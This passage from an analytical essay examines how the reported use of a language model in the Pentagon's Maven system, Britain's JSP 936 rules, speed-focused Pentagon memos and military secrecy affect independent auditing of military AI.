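
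Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department had signalled that people should implement the tenets, but in a memo rather than a department instruction. That may explain why four offices could write requirements without them.

### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

Much of what the public knows about the language model in Maven during the 2026 campaign against Iran comes from anonymous sources.

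| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| American forces used AI in the campaign | Admiral Brad Cooper's public statement of March 2026 |
| Claude ran on classified government networks | Anthropic's own statement of June 2024 |
| The language model in Maven was Claude | Press reports that rely on unnamed people |
| It proposed and ranked targets | Press reports that rely on unnamed people |
| A person made every final decision | Cooper's promise, without figures for the time spent or the targets rejected |
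| The combined system was accurate enough | No public test |

The reports are plausible. Harris and Cho write that agencies had reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. An earlier report comes third hand from the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, whose article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites Al Jazeera as saying that American forces had reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Neither account shows what the model did for any particular strike on Iran.

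The public test results are of little use for judging how Claude performs inside Maven. Maven's published accuracy figures are for recognising objects in images, and the Pentagon's red-teaming exercise in military medicine involved different tasks. The military may well have tested Claude inside Maven and classified the results, but an outside auditor cannot tell whether it did.

The auditor also could not establish which version of the model ran, what instructions it had, or whether it produced coordinates itself or only summarised reports that contained them. The number of wrong suggestions and the share that analysts caught are unknown. The journalists who investigated Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's death had the same problem.

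An auditor of the language model needs to know how many targets were the right ones. The number of successful strikes measures only how accurately weapons hit their assigned targets, because a missile that destroys a building on the target list counts as a hit even if the building should never have been on the list.

If the Pentagon replaces Claude in Maven with a competitor's model because of its dispute with Anthropic, any error rates it measured for Claude will no longer apply. Someone would have to repeat the tests with the new model, its new instructions and the same analysts, perhaps within 30 days and during a war. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems.

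### Britain's rules for dependable AI

The British equivalent is *JSP 936*, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It gives project teams duties based on five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

Unlike Directive 3000.09, the British directive covers AI throughout defence, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon, so a British summariser would fall under it. Defence organisations must follow it, whereas the American tenets that would apply to the summariser are those in Czyz's memo.

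The ministry mostly checks its own compliance. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it applies the rules. This gives auditors a named person to contact, some improvement on the American council, which went months without meeting. But the officer works for the organisation that wants the system. The Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety across the armed forces, is more independent of the projects but is still part of the ministry. Parliament's Defence Committee and the National Audit Office are outside the ministry, but they examine only a few subjects a year and do not test software.

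A British project could follow all the rules without publishing an error rate. British rules are better on paper than American ones because they make more duties compulsory, but there are no public figures on whether British summarisers make fewer mistakes.

### Speed and its critics

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable" and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than imperfectly aligned AI.

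ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 that sets rules for defences against drones. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. If another service has already tested the same configuration for the same use, they must use that service's results. If officials judge from the tests that the risk is low or manageable, they give temporary or conditional approval while the paperwork continues. Lawyers have ten days to review a weapon once they have the information they need.

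This seems largely right, because a base under drone attack is in danger every night that its defences sit in a warehouse, and a second safety review of the same equipment may add nothing. The memo also still ties approval to evidence, since a temporary approval depends on test results and a material change that creates new risk allows a new safety review. The 30-day rule for AI models has no such tie to evidence. The 30 days start when a company releases a product, regardless of what is known about its performance.

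Critics mostly deny that the military must choose between speed and safety. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, because testing shows troops what a system can and cannot do. GAO similarly says that troops adopt tools faster when they trust them. This holds for a summariser that analysts abandon after a week of false alarms, but less so for a tool whose users cannot see its errors and may trust it quickly and wrongly.

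Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September 2026 that they were increasingly concerned that the agencies had put acceleration and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. Don Bacon, a Republican member of the House, had complained a year earlier that it was unclear who was responsible for what.

Some delay comes from testing too late. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports on another GAO study, which compared the department's test policies with leading practice in product development. The policies did not do enough to involve testers early, test repeatedly, use digital models of the product and collect user feedback throughout development. Linguists who see the summariser's first version can report its trouble with Korean verbs while it is still easy to fix. If they first see it a week before the ship sails,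 they can only delay it or let it go as it is. Cutting the test staff makes early testing harder, which works against the cuts' goal of speed.

### What secrecy hides, and who can still look

The armed forces classify what a military AI system does and how well it does it, and the supplier keeps its training data and methods confidential. A security clearance gives an auditor access to the classified information but not to the supplier's. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises answers to a GAO survey, mentions an example of each kind of secrecy. The Marine Corps said that tools for Responsible AI were not available in its classified environment. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

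Secrecy can even keep auditors from knowing that a system exists. An earlier GAO review found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones.

Cleared auditors within the Department of Defense can do nearly everything this audit requires. They can run the model on the network where analysts use it, plant errors, read the logs and compare a target list with the intelligence behind it. The department's Inspector General has evaluated its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and found, in a published but redacted report, that basic documents were still in draft in June 2024, which left the office's responsibilities unclear. An inspector general is independent of the programmes but not entirely safe from pressure. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with those of more than a dozen other agencies.

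GAO is outside the executive branch. It can examine sensitive material and publish a version of its report that omits it, as it did with its earlier review of the AI strategy. It also has some experience testing models directly, from covertly trying to get past the safeguards of commercial chatbots. But it cannot make anyone act on its recommendations. The Pentagon agreed to both October recommendations, a charter for the council and action on staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October. An older GAO recommendation, that the CDAO set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, also remains open. Congress could turn such recommendations into law, and GAO has asked it to consider doing so for two earlier ones.

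Legislators with clearances can read the classified results, but few have the time or training to notice that 3,000 tests used only ten articles. They would do better to have a cleared technical team check the method and brief them on it.

Militaries could publish more of their test results than they usually do. An enemy who learned that the summariser misses threats in sarcastic editorials would start writing such editorials, so that finding should stay secret. But an enemy gains very little from knowing that an independent team tested the current version on 3,000 articles, that the summariser invented two threats, and that analysts caught four in five of the errors planted in their work. The military could publish those numbers with the test date and the name of the person who signed the report, and keep the articles classified.
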